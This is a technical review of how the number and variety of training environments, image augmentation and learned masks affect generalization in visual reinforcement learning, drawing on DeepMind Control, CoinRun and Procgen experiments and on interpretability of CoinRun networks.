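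*Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) avoids this problem because each run draws its own clips from a set of 817 and the test uses a separate set of 90. Each run gets four or five ten-second clips, enough to supply 1,000 frames. Because the number of frames is fixed, the design can't show what another clip would add, but it does suggest counting frames instead of clips. A clip that starts from a random frame already gives the agent a few hundred backgrounds, though they resemble one another, and the amount of variety in "one environment" can differ greatly between clips.

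In the colour experiment, the extra environments add very little variety. At the start of an episode, each colour channel takes a random value within β of the original, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then drifts. The pair of environments has β = 0.1 and β = 0.2, and the third environment has β = 0.15. Any starting colour possible in the third environment is also possible in the one with β = 0.2, so the third adds no new colours. If the agent divides its time equally, it spends a third of its training with the widest range of colours instead of half, which alone might stop the return from rising.

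The single colour environment has a strength β in the same range, from 0.1 to 0.2, and the exact value affects how to interpret any gain from adding a second environment. If β is 0.1, the second environment doubles the range of colours, so a gain could come from stronger variation rather than from the number of environments. If β is 0.2, the second environment adds only milder versions of what the agent already sees.

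The test environment has β = 0.5. For an original colour in the middle of the scale, only 40% of the test's starting values in each channel are within 0.2 of the original, so about 6% of starting colours are within 0.2 in all three channels. The colours also drift 2.5 times as fast as at β = 0.2. The colour scores therefore measure extrapolation to much stronger changes, and environments evenly spaced between β = 0.1 and 0.2 are unlikely to help much with that.

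Wang and colleagues do not say whether the 500,000 training steps are the total or the number for each environment. Their algorithm visits the environments in turn, so if 500,000 is the total, an agent with three videos gets about 167,000 steps with each, and having less practice with each video could hide a benefit of adding the third. If each environment gets 500,000 steps, the same agent trains for 1.5 million steps, three times as many as the agent with one video, and the extra practice could improve its performance even if the variety does not.

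### Too few distractions, or too many

Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for why one and three environments are both harder than two. With one, the agent may easily encode spurious information, while with three, it may struggle to pick out the task-relevant information from so many distractions. They cite image recognition research for each claim.

The background scores fit the first half, since four of the five methods did better with two videos than with one. But if Park and colleagues are right about unfamiliar images, scores would rise even if no agent relied on a false cue, because a second video would make fewer images unfamiliar. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to alter the training video, for example by playing it out of order, and see whether the agent's actions change.

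The results fit the second half of the explanation less well. When the number of environments increased from two to three, return rose in five rows of the table and fell in five. DrQ, which has no special means of isolating the task, improved with both a third video and a third colour environment, while the return of CRESP-T, which is designed to isolate the task, fell slightly in both cases. CRESP's drop from 526 to 455 with colours is the best evidence for the explanation, but the drop is smaller than its standard error of about 100.

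If a third distraction makes the task harder to learn, return should fall in the training environments too, whereas an agent that relies on a spurious feature should do well in training and badly in the test. Wang and colleagues' learning curves all show unseen environments, so they can't be used to distinguish these cases. Wang and colleagues also measured how much information about the background the representations contained, which would have been a more direct test, but only for agents trained in two environments.

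The scores do not support their further conclusion that CRESP and CRESP-T are insensitive to spurious information. They base it on the two methods having a larger lead with one colour environment than with one background, since backgrounds usually contain more spurious information. The opposite inference seems more natural, because a method that ignored spurious information should have its largest lead where the other methods are exposed to the most of it. With a single background video, CRESP-T was 45 points behind DrQ.

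There is little other evidence on small numbers of training environments. Cherepanov and colleagues' results with one and three training backgrounds agree with the rise from one video to two, but their experiments, too, changed which backgrounds were used along with how many.

### Two invariance methods with two environments

Wang and colleagues ran two more methods, MISA and DBC, only with two environments. MISA is the image version of the causal method by Zhang and colleagues, and DBC is a bisimulation method. MISA averaged 269 ± 65 with backgrounds and 147 ± 54 with colours, and DBC 186 ± 30 and 137 ± 23. For comparison, plain SAC scored 191 and 122. Yang and colleagues published separate scores for each task in the earlier version, with standard deviations over six runs:

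| Task | MISA, backgrounds | DBC, backgrounds | MISA, colours | DBC, colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup | 123 ± 44 | 113 ± 133 | 370 ± 88 | 243 ± 106 |
| Cart and pole | 240 ± 156 | 296 ± 213 | 169 ± 1 | 129 ± 18 |
| Cheetah | 178 ± 21 | 133 ± 98 | 41 ± 4 | 147 ± 47 |
| Finger spin | 607 ± 44 | 154 ± 149 | 2 ± 1 | 25 ± 34 |
| Reacher | 360 ± 91 | 129 ± 64 | 72 ± 69 | 168 ± 4 |
| Walker | 170 ± 21 | 119 ± 46 | 94 ± 3 | 140 ± 57 |

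MISA did fairly well on the finger task with new backgrounds and failed completely on it with new colours. Its low average scores are consistent with the theory that invariance needs many more than two environments, but they may be a poor test of it. MISA is meant to produce invariance through a penalty for encoding the environment, which requires knowing which environment each image came from. Wang and colleagues say that none of the methods in their comparison used environment labels. If that includes MISA, it ran without this penalty.

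### Altering images instead of adding environments

An engineer who has only one environment can alter its images during training, a technique called *data augmentation*. Wang and colleagues allowed only slight cropping, because stronger alterations build in assumptions about how the test will differ from training. Other researchers accept those assumptions and train in a single environment.

SVEA, a method from 2021, uses alterations only when training the critic. Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues (2024), in *MaDi*, set out how it works and build on it. A single update has five steps:

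1. Take a stored experience from the agent's memory, consisting of an image o, the action a, the reward r and the next image o′.
2. Make an altered copy of the image, δ(o) = ½o + ½p, where p is a random photograph from Places, a large collection of pictures of scenes. The result looks like the walker seen through a half-transparent photograph.
3. Compute a target value from the clean next image, y = r + γQ̄(o′, a′). Here a′ is the action the current policy would take next, and Q̄ is a slowly changing copy of the critic. (The full formula also has a bonus for varied actions.)
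4. Adjust the critic and the encoder so that the estimates for both o and δ(o) move toward y.
5. Adjust the policy using the clean image only.

The third step uses only unaltered images, because altered ones would make the critic's target value change with every new photograph. The policy never receives altered images, but it shares the critic's encoder, so it benefits from what the encoder learns in the fourth step.

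SVEA's augmentation shows the agent the same pose, action and target with and without the photograph, which makes it much easier to learn that the photograph is irrelevant. A second environment rarely provides this comparison, because an agent trained on two videos seldom sees the walker in exactly the same pose in front of both.

The cart example shows both why this works and what it depends on. With w = 1 as the only environment, the training error is zero whenever u + v = k, so the agent may rely on the scenery. Now suppose that half the training examples have random noise of variance σ² added to the position of the scenery. The average error becomes

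(u + v − k)² + ½σ²v²

which is zero only at (k, 0), the solution that ignores the scenery. One environment is then enough. But if noise of the same size also affects the position of the cart, the average error is

(u + v − k)² + ½σ²(u² + v²)

and its minimum has u = v, with equal weight on the cart and the scenery, as in training without noise. The alteration has to disturb the irrelevant feature more than the relevant one. A photograph laid over the whole image covers the walker as well, but its outline usually remains visible, and a deep network can learn to find it. Whoever designs the alteration therefore has to know roughly which parts of an image are irrelevant. With a second environment, the data can reveal that by themselves.

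### Transfer from a single clean environment

Researchers usually test such methods on Hansen and Wang's DeepMind Control Generalization Benchmark. The agent trains in the original environment with its plain background, then is tested on new colours or new videos. The easy video test has 10 videos and leaves the floor visible, while the hard one has 100 and hides it.

Grooten and colleagues trained each agent for 500,000 steps with five random seeds. On the easy videos, the average return over six tasks was 563 for SAC, 763 for DrQ and 845 for SVEA. On the hard videos, it was 175 for SAC and 481 for SVEA. By overlaying photographs during training, SVEA nearly tripled SAC's return on the hard videos without a second training environment. The photographs include no frames from the test videos, so the agents could not have memorised those frames.

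It is hard to judge whether this helps more than a second or third real video, because the two kinds of study use different tests. On the four tasks they share, SVEA averaged 781 on the easy videos after training on no videos, while CRESP averaged 732 in the experiments of Yang and colleagues after training on two. DrQ, which both studies included, scored 673 in the first test and 598 in the second, so the first is probably easier. SVEA scored 16% higher than DrQ in the first test, and CRESP scored 22% higher in the second. A direct comparison would train agents with one, two and three videos, each time with and without the photographs.

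Scores for the same method also differ a lot between papers. Zhou, Wu and Tan, in *PQDA* (2026), ran several of the same methods on the easy videos. SAC scored 782 on the cart-and-pole swing-up in *MaDi* and 175 in *PQDA*. On a task where the walker only has to stand, Hansen and Wang's SODA scored 147 in *MaDi* and 924 in *PQDA*. Differences this large are a reason to compare methods only within a paper.

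### Learned masks

MaDi, the method of Grooten and colleagues, adds a small mask network in front of the encoder. The network gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1 and multiplies the pixel by it, so pixels given a number near 0 turn almost black. The mask network learns from the critic's errors, without a training objective of its own, and adds only 0.2% to the number of parameters.

The reason for masking a pixel comes from augmentation. Whenever the agent revisits a stored state, the photograph gives each background pixel a new value, while the target stays the same. Darkening those pixels removes a source of error. Darkening the walker's leg would make the critic's estimates worse, so the mask leaves it visible. Grooten and colleagues tested this account by training with and without each component. The scores are averages on the hard videos:

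| Training images | No mask | Learned mask |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 175 | 183 |
| With overlaid photographs | 481 | 664 |

The mask added 183 points with photographs but only 8 without them. In the clean environment the background never changes, so hiding it does not help the critic, as with the wallpaper in the kitchens of Zhang and colleagues. A mask relies on variety in the training images, which it cannot create itself. The gain also varied by task. The mask raised SVEA's score from 327 to 758 on the ball-in-cup task but lowered it slightly, from 526 to 504, on the walking task.

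Grooten and colleagues define a distraction as a pixel that could change without affecting the best action or that action's value. This definition is too broad for images. Changing any one pixel of the walker's leg would leave the leg easy to see, so almost every pixel counts as a distraction on its own, even though hiding all of them would hide the walker. In practice, the mask avoids this problem because the critic's errors depend on the whole masked image.

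The MaDi paper also tests the method on a real robot arm that has to move a camera toward a red circle on a screen. The agents trained with a plain screen background and were then tested with five background videos. Near the end of an episode, MaDi's average reward per step was 1.95 in training and 0.74 in the test, while SVEA's was 1.18 and 0.47. MaDi did better in both settings, but for each method the test reward was about 40% of the training reward, so the mask's advantage here seems to come mainly from learning the original task better.

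### Recolouring the body

Overlaid photographs mostly vary the background. Zhou, Wu and Tan argue that such photographs do little to prepare an agent for changes in the colour or texture of its body, and their method handles the body and background separately. It first models each pixel's usual colour, then classes pixels that deviate from it as the moving body and the rest as background. During training, the method randomly changes the body's hue, saturation, brightness and contrast and replaces the background with a photograph.

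The table shows their average returns over five tasks, again after training in the clean environment. SGQN uses saliency maps to guide the encoder, and SMG combines image alterations and masks with extra training tasks.

| Method | Mild colour changes | Strong colour changes | Easy videos | Hard videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 350 | 314 | 267 | 116 |
| SVEA | 736 | 646 | 686 | 426 |
| SGQN | 728 | 593 | 733 | 590 |
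| SMG | 807 | 697 | 801 | 749 |
| PQDA | 836 | 821 | 831 | 754 |

PQDA's largest lead over SMG, 124 points, is on strong colour changes, the kind of change its new augmentation adds to training. On the hard videos, PQDA leads by only 5 points, and it trails SMG on the cheetah task, 185 to 303. This suggests that augmentation helps mainly with the factors it varies.

The improvement may not come entirely from recolouring, because PQDA also changes how the critic learns. The usual consistency rule penalises the critic for valuing the same action differently in a clean and an altered image. For the altered image, PQDA instead uses the action that the current policy would choose. Zhou, Wu and Tan prove that the difference between the two values is at most proportional to how much the alteration changes the image. But this bound holds only if the action for the clean image also comes from the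 current policy, and their formula takes that action from memory. If the two actions differ, their values should often differ too, but the penalty still pushes the values together.

The method for finding the body works because the background in the clean environment stands still. If a video were playing behind the walker, the method would probably treat the moving parts of the video as body too, and recolour them instead of replacing them. PQDA is therefore a substitute for more environments only where the one available environment is already fairly clean.

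### Other kinds of visual change

Colours and background videos are a small part of what can change. Brown and Berseth (2025), in *SegDAC*, built a broader test because earlier work had shown that the DeepMind benchmark does not fully represent realistic environments. Their test has eight robot tasks, with up to twelve kinds of change per task. It varies the background, the camera's position and field of view, the lighting, and the colour and texture of the table and the objects. All agents trained for a million steps without any of these changes.

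MaDi's score fell from 0.37 to 0.15 under the hardest changes. The score averages only the middle half of the results to reduce the influence of extreme runs. Most of the older methods handled mild changes, but DrQ-v2, a successor to DrQ that only shifts images slightly, dropped sharply even then. The hardest level includes changes such as a cube with the same texture as the target, so an agent might fail there because the image is ambiguous rather than because it learned a false cue.

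Brown and Berseth's own method, SegDAC, uses neither image alterations nor extra environments. Two networks pretrained on large image collections find the objects in each picture and outline them, and the agent learns to act from a list of those objects. Under the hardest changes, its score fell from 0.41 to 0.30, so it kept nearly three quarters. In effect, the agent benefits from the visual variety in the data used to train the other networks. People also supply a list of words for each task, such as "cube" or "bowl", naming the objects for the first network to find. SegDAC differs from MaDi in many other ways, so comparing them does not show how much of SegDAC's advantage comes from the pretrained networks.

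All the methods, including SegDAC, did badly when the camera moved a long way. Moving the camera changes the position, size and shape of everything the agent has to act on. Overlaying a photograph leaves every object at the same place in the image, so an agent trained with overlays has had no practice with a new viewpoint. Simple alterations to a recorded image cannot reproduce a new viewpoint as easily as they reproduce a new background, because the image does not contain the parts of the scene that would come into view.

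## From a hundred to a hundred thousand game levels

Comparisons of one, two and three training environments can't show how transfer changes with much larger numbers, and which videos are used can matter as much as how many. Games with randomly generated levels avoid both problems, because a researcher can generate as many levels as an experiment needs and draw a new set for every run.

### CoinRun, from 100 levels to an unlimited supply

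*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tests CoinRun agents trained on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply in which practically every episode brings a new level. Every agent trained with PPO for 256 million steps. The researchers ran each condition five times and generated new training levels each time. The coin is the only source of reward, so the scores are in effect percentages of levels solved.

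| Training levels | NatureCNN, training | NatureCNN, unseen | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 levels, both networks solved nearly every training level but only two thirds of the new ones. With 4,000 levels, the gap between performance on training and new levels had almost disappeared for IMPALA but was still 12 points for NatureCNN, which needed 16,000 levels to bring it below 2. The number of levels required therefore depends on the network as well as the game.

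Between 100 and 16,000 levels, IMPALA's gap shrank by about 33 points, nearly all of it because scores on unseen levels improved. About a third of the reduction in NatureCNN's gap came instead from a lower training score, apparently because the simpler network could not fit so many levels.

The theoretical bound shrinks as 1/√m, but it is only an upper limit, and the actual gap can close faster. From 1,000 to 4,000 levels, NatureCNN's gap roughly halved, from 23 points to 12, in line with 1/√m, while IMPALA's fell from 13 to 2.

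### Why training scores can rise too

A harder version, CoinRun-Platforms, gives a very different curve. Its levels are larger, with several coins scattered over the platforms, so the agent has to explore and sometimes backtrack. Each coin earns 1 point, and collecting all of them earns another 9. The agents used an IMPALA network with memory and trained for 2 billion steps, with three runs per condition.

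| Training levels | Training score | Unseen score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 | 11.8 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 | 1.5 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 | 0.3 |
| 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 0.1 |
| 409,600 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 | 0.1 |

The gap had almost closed at 6,400 levels, but the score on unseen levels was 40% higher when the supply of training levels was unlimited.

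The training score fell as the number of training levels grew to 1,600, and then rose. The rise is surprising because in supervised learning a larger training set is usually harder to fit. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* attributes it to an *implicit curriculum*. A curriculum teaches easy material before hard material. The generator produces levels in no particular order of difficulty, but an agent starts to earn reward on the easy ones first, and what it learns there can help it with the rest.

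Suppose a hard level has ten gaps to jump and an untrained agent has a 50% chance of clearing each one. It reaches the end about once in 1,000 attempts, so it almost never gets a reward to learn from. If practice on easier levels raises its chance per gap to 90%, it reaches the end about once in three attempts, which is often enough to learn from the reward.

A set of 100 levels also contains easy ones, so the mixture of difficulties can't be the whole explanation. An agent trained on few levels can memorize what to do in each, but those moves don't help in other levels. As the number of levels grows, memorizing becomes impractical and the agent has to learn skills that carry over between training levels. On this reading, the low point comes at 1,600 levels because that is too many to memorize but too few to teach general skills well.

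Cobbe and colleagues found the same rise in many of the Procgen games and connected it with exploration, the search for actions that bring reward. In each of eight games, they picked one difficult level on which an agent acting at random is extremely unlikely to find any reward. PPO trained on that level alone had an average return of zero after 200 million steps, though it makes good progress when trained on the full range of levels.

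None of these experiments removed the easy levels to see whether the rise disappeared. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) came closer in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*. In a game based on *Frogger*, where the player crosses roads and rivers, they gave some agents a new level of maximum difficulty in every episode. After 40 million steps, these agents won practically no test levels. Other agents, which won 57% of the hard test levels, began with the easiest levels, and the difficulty rose by a hundredth of its range after each win and fell by the same amount after each loss.

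Easy levels can thus determine whether an agent learns a game at all. The same schedule did worse than constant maximum difficulty in two of the other three games, *Solarfox* and *Boulderdash*, because the agents never progressed to hard levels. Training on a random mixture avoids this risk, since hard levels keep appearing however badly the agent plays.

### Two hundred million steps, divided among the levels

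In the main Procgen experiment, from 2020, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels in each of the 16 games, with four runs per condition. Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels.

All agents trained for 200 million steps, so an agent with more levels had less practice on each:

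| Training levels | Steps per level |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 200,000 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 |

A good CoinRun agent takes 50 to 500 steps to finish a level, so 2,000 steps allow 4 to 40 complete runs, and 2 million steps allow 4,000 to 40,000. The horizontal axis of these curves therefore reflects both the variety of the levels and how rarely each one repeats. An agent trained on 100,000 levels has little opportunity to memorize any of them, even if its network could do so.

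A fixed training budget can distort the comparison between small and large numbers of levels. With many levels, training may stop too early. In CoinRun-Platforms, 2 billion steps were not enough for any agent to finish learning, and an agent trained on unlimited levels scored 16 after 2 billion steps and about 20 after 6 billion. With few levels, training may go on too long. The PPO agents of Ghosh and colleagues overfitted so badly on a small number of training mazes that they scored below random play, which is roughly where an untrained agent starts. Curves at several budgets would show how much of the benefit of extra levels depends on training time.

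An agent can also encounter fewer levels than are available. In a separate experiment with the easier versions of the games, Cobbe and colleagues put the levels in a fixed order, with no limit on how many the agent could reach. The agent always started at the first level and moved to the next only if it succeeded, as in many commercial games. It rarely got past the twentieth level. In most games, it became competent at the first several levels, but testing it on levels in random order showed that it had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

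### Layout and appearance change together

A new Procgen level changes the layout as well as the appearance, whereas a new background video changes only the appearance. If 10,000 levels close the generalization gap, we can't tell how many the agent needed to learn to ignore the background and how many it needed to learn to jump over unfamiliar obstacles.

RandomMazes, a third game in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, suggests that layout can account for a large gap even when scenery contributes little. The agent sees a small part of a maze that contains only walls, empty cells, a goal and the agent itself, with no backgrounds or decorations to mislead it.

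| Training levels | Training score | Unseen score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 64,000 | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| 128,000 | 99.1 | 99.1 |

With 4,000 training levels, the gap between performance on training and unseen levels was 15 points in the plain mazes and 2 in CoinRun with the IMPALA network, although CoinRun looks far more varied. The maze agents also needed memory to find their way, and the researchers suspected that the agents' type of memory transfers poorly. Misleading backgrounds did not cause the gap in the mazes. Such a gap is therefore poor evidence that an agent relies on spurious visual features, and the number of levels needed to close it is little help in estimating how many backgrounds an agent would need to see.

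Adding levels also doesn't remove patterns that all levels share, such as the coin's position at the right-hand end of CoinRun levels. To isolate the effect of appearance, a researcher would have to generate the same set of layouts with one look, ten looks and a thousand looks. Cherepanov and colleagues' platform game allows this, but they compared only a few looks at a time.

### The variety of the generator and the choice of test

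*Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (Andres, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023) compared the number of training levels agents needed in two Procgen games, Ninja and Climber, and in MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds where the agent opens doors, moves objects and finds a goal. In four MiniGrid tasks, about 1,000 levels were enough for agents to do as well on unseen levels as on training levels, while the two Procgen games required more than 10,000. Andres and colleagues attribute the difference to Procgen's greater variability.

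That is plausible, but the experiments differed in many other ways. The Procgen curves come from agents that Cobbe and colleagues trained with PPO for 200 million steps. The MiniGrid agents trained for 10 to 20 million steps with a method that also imitates the agent's own best attempts and rewards exploration. They saw a 7-by-7 grid of symbols for objects and colours, so they didn't have to learn to recognise anything in a picture. RandomMazes is also a grid and needed at least 64,000 levels, so we can't assume that grid worlds need few.

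Even a generator that can produce an enormous number of levels may not cover the ones that matter. Justesen and colleagues wrote generators for four games, with roughly 10⁸ to 10²⁴ possible levels per game depending on the difficulty. They tested agents on new generated levels and on five human-designed levels. The table gives average scores in a game based on *The Legend of Zelda*, after 60 million training steps.

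| Training levels | Hard generated levels | First four human-designed levels | Fifth human-designed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four human-designed levels | 2.37 | 7.37 (training levels) | 1.91 |
| New generated level every episode, constant maximum difficulty | 3.56 | 2.04 | −0.62 |
| New generated level every episode, rising difficulty | 4.28 | 2.59 | 0.96 |
| None (random play) | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
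| Highest possible score | 6.87 | 8.50 | 8.00 |

On the fifth human-designed level, agents trained on only the other four did better than agents trained on an unlimited supply of generated levels. Those trained at constant maximum difficulty scored below random play. On generated levels, the order was reversed. Each score is an average over 120 attempts by four trained agents, and Justesen and colleagues give no error estimates, so the smaller differences may be noise. The reversal still shows that the number of training levels needed depends on the test.

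In *Frogger*, the agents that won 57% of hard generated levels won none of the human-designed ones. One of those levels has a river in the row where the player starts, a layout the generator never produces. In *Solarfox*, where the player collects gems while dodging fire, agents transferred well. Those trained at maximum difficulty earned 63% of the highest possible score on hard generated levels and between 45% and 76% on the human-designed ones.

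To see how similar the generated levels were to the human-designed ones, Justesen and colleagues generated 1,000 hard levels per game, reduced each level to two numbers that captured as much of the variation as possible, and looked for clusters. In *Solarfox*, the human-designed levels lay inside two of the three clusters of generated ones. In *Boulderdash*, they all lay far outside. Agents trained on *Boulderdash* at maximum difficulty earned 28% of the possible score on generated levels but only 10% to 20% on human-designed ones. The method is a rough guide at best, because two numbers can't describe everything that makes a level hard. In *Zelda*, the human-designed levels fell within the generated cluster, yet transfer to them was weak.

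### What else matters at a fixed number of levels

Song and colleagues trained 16 network designs, most of them from image recognition, on 100 CoinRun levels. Thirteen had a training score of 10 and the other three 9, rounded to the nearest half point. Their scores on unseen levels ranged from 2.5 to 6.5:

| Network | Training score | Unseen score |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 10 | 6.5 |
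| Inception-v4, ShakeShake | 10 | 6 |
| IMPALA-LARGE with batch normalization, MobileNet (two versions), ResNet-50, ResNet-152 | 10 | 5.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 10 | 5 |
| NASNet (two versions) | 10 | 4 and 4.5 |
| AlexNet, CifarNet | 10 | 3 |
| VGG (two versions) | 9 | 3 |
| Relational Memory Core | 9 | 2.5 |

The training score barely predicts transfer here. Depth alone doesn't explain the ranking either, because the ResNet designs with 50 and 152 layers scored the same on unseen levels. As in the linear regulator, the network's design affects which policy training reaches among the many that perform equally well in training.

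A better network can make up for having far fewer training levels. In the first CoinRun table, IMPALA trained on 1,000 levels did about as well on unseen levels as NatureCNN trained on 8,000, which scored 84.0. But the two networks did equally well when trained on only 100 levels, so IMPALA's advantage appeared only with larger training sets.

Other changes to training also improve performance on unseen levels. With 500 training levels, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* found gains from penalising large weights, from covering random rectangles of the image, and from batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network. Combining the three was only slightly better than using one, perhaps because they address similar causes. Adding randomness to the agent's actions helped more than any of them. A random action puts the agent in situations that a memorized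 series of moves would never reach.

An agent can also spend more of its training time on the levels it can learn most from. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) describes *prioritized level replay*, which scores each level's learning potential after the agent has played it, for example by the average size of the critic's errors. The method replays high-scoring levels more often, and returns to levels it has not used for a while to keep their scores up to date. In the easy versions of the 16 Procgen games, it significantly reduced the generalization gap in 7 games compared with choosing levels at random. UCB-DrAC, which alters training images, did so in 5, and the two methods together did so in 10. None of the agents had extra training levels.

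### More levels or more recordings

All the agents described so far chose their own actions during training and learned from the results. Others learn only from recordings of earlier play. *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You et al., 2023) compared the two approaches and found that agents trained on recordings did worse in new environments. One likely reason is that an agent that plays during training sees what happens after its own mistakes, while recordings may never show those situations.

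The amount of recorded data and the number of levels it covers are easy to confuse. Andres and colleagues limited every dataset to 10,000 recorded steps. In Ninja, where an episode took about 80 steps, this covered 62 to 74 levels. In Climber, where an episode took 435 to 625 steps, it covered only two to four. They concluded from these two games that diverse recordings matter more than recordings of expert play.

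In their MiniGrid experiments, agents that only copied the recordings, which came from between 68 and 296 levels, did poorly over the full range of levels. But as few as 2 to 20 recordings, each from a different level, could give agents enough of a start for ordinary training to solve the task. The recordings helped the agents find their first rewards, and the transfer came from later practice on 10,000 levels.

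*Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) also uses recordings, with a million steps per game from a mixture of random, intermediate and expert play. An agent then trains inside a model of the game learned from this data. Each game's recordings come from 200 levels, an average of 5,000 steps per level. Because the number of levels is the same throughout, the study can compare training methods at that level count but cannot measure how much another 200 levels would add.

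### Whether the scores are better than chance

A generalization gap of 2 points would mean something different if random play scored 5 than if it scored 0. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, recommends measuring random play's score on the same levels and reporting it next to the gap. Keshari trained PPO agents for 8 million steps on 200 levels in each of eight Procgen games and tested them on 100 other levels.

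The test also depends on how the agent turns its policy into actions. A policy such as PPO's gives each action a probability. The tester can let the agent draw its actions at random according to these probabilities, as it does in training, or make it always take the likeliest one. Here are the unseen scores for five of the games:

| Game | Random play | Actions drawn by probability | Likeliest action only |
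|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

The same Miner agents scored five times as much as random play when their actions included some randomness, but only about half as much as random play when they always took the likeliest action. Keshari suggests that an agent that always takes its likeliest action may repeat a failing move indefinitely, while some randomness would eventually get it past the obstacle. This is plausible, but the study doesn't isolate the mechanism. In FruitBot, always taking the likeliest action was better, so no simple correction converts scores under one rule into scores under the other.

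In Heist, the player collects keys to reach a gem. After 25 million steps, the agents scored 6.94 on training levels and 3.00 on unseen ones. Random play scored 3.54 and 3.15 on the same two sets, so the agents had learned a good deal about the training levels but nothing that measurably helped them on new ones. Without the random-play scores, the agents' results could be misread as showing that a little under half of what they had learned transferred.

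Keshari also inspected the published code of twelve Procgen projects. Eleven test on unseen levels, and all eleven sample actions from the policy's probabilities for agents like PPO's. Nine do this without explicitly choosing it in their testing code. Six, including the original Procgen code, report a running average collected during training, so each test score combines results from several successive versions of the policy. Keshari does not claim that any published result is wrong, and treats scores on training and unseen levels as comparable in these projects because each project uses the same procedure for both.

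This mainly affects the lower end of the level-count curves. An agent trained on 100 CoinRun levels solved 67% of new ones. In the Procgen version of the game, random play solves about 33%, and Cobbe and colleagues put the score of an agent trained without seeing the image at 50%. If those figures roughly hold for the original version, training on 100 levels closed only a third of the gap between that 50% and the 98% reached with unlimited levels. Similarly, five of Song and colleagues' 16 networks scored 3 or less on unseen levels, which would be no better than random play. The upper end of the CoinRun curve is not affected, because 98% is far above both 33% and 50%.

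Keshari's own agents were weak, averaging 0.19 on unseen levels after 8 million steps. This is on Cobbe and colleagues' scale, where 0 is roughly what an agent achieves without seeing the image and 1 is close to the best possible. The choice of rule matters most for such agents, whose policies still spread probability across several actions. It made little difference in StarPilot, where the policy most strongly favored one action. All of Keshari's agents trained on 200 levels, so the study doesn't show how either rule would change the shape of a curve from 100 to 100,000 levels.

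## What trained networks encode

Agents that train on more CoinRun levels solve more unseen levels, but their scores do not show what changed inside the network. The network may have stopped relying on the background, or it may still rely on the background but have become better at jumping. Researchers have tried to find out by examining the activations that a trained network computes from an image.

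### Finding objects inside a CoinRun network

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, trained a CoinRun agent with PPO for about 2 billion steps on an unlimited supply of levels. The agent's critic estimates the chance of reaching the coin, with a slight discount for time. To find out which objects raise or lower this estimate, they used four steps:

1. Record the output of the third of the network's five layers of image filters. This layer has 32 channels, each of which responds to certain visual patterns wherever they appear in the image.
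2. Divide the critic's estimate among these responses, using a method called *integrated gradients*. It scales all the responses up together from zero to their actual values and measures along the way how sensitive the estimate is to each one.
3. Do this for a few thousand images and compress the 32 channels into a handful of combinations that account for most of the effect on the estimate. Each combination is a *feature*.
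4. Look at the image patches that activate each feature most strongly, and name it accordingly, for example "coin" or "buzzsaw".

In symbols, the second step is

attribution = A ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA) dα

where A is the list of responses, F is the rest of the network up to the critic's estimate, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The attributions add up to F(A) − F(0), so together they account for the whole difference between the estimate for this image and the estimate when the layer is silent.

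Hilton and colleagues then checked the labels by deleting features. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the 32 channels, and they edited the next layer's weights to remove any input along that direction. Without the buzzsaw feature, the agent died on buzzsaws in 12.76% of levels, up from 0.37%, while failures from other causes hardly changed. When they made the buzzsaws invisible in the image, it died on them in 32.20% of levels. Deleting the feature had about 39% of the effect of hiding the buzzsaws, so the network also detects them in other ways.

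### The diversity hypothesis

These features largely disappeared when the agent trained on a fixed set of 100 levels. The critic's estimate then rose smoothly through each level, which suggests that the network had memorized how many steps remained. The features that produced this estimate responded to irrelevant background objects.

Hilton and colleagues trained two networks at each of seven level counts to measure the change. Two researchers independently rated eight features per network on whether each consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the critic's estimate made sense. The table shows averages over the two networks and the four ratings.

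| Training levels | Unseen levels solved | Features rated interpretable | Lowest and highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4%, 53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6%, 23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10%, 21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24%, 45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54%, 90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75%, 90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70%, 96% |

All the networks solved more than 99% of their training levels. As the number of training levels increased from 100 to 1,000, success on unseen levels rose by 11 points but the share of interpretable features did not, so the two measures do not always rise together.

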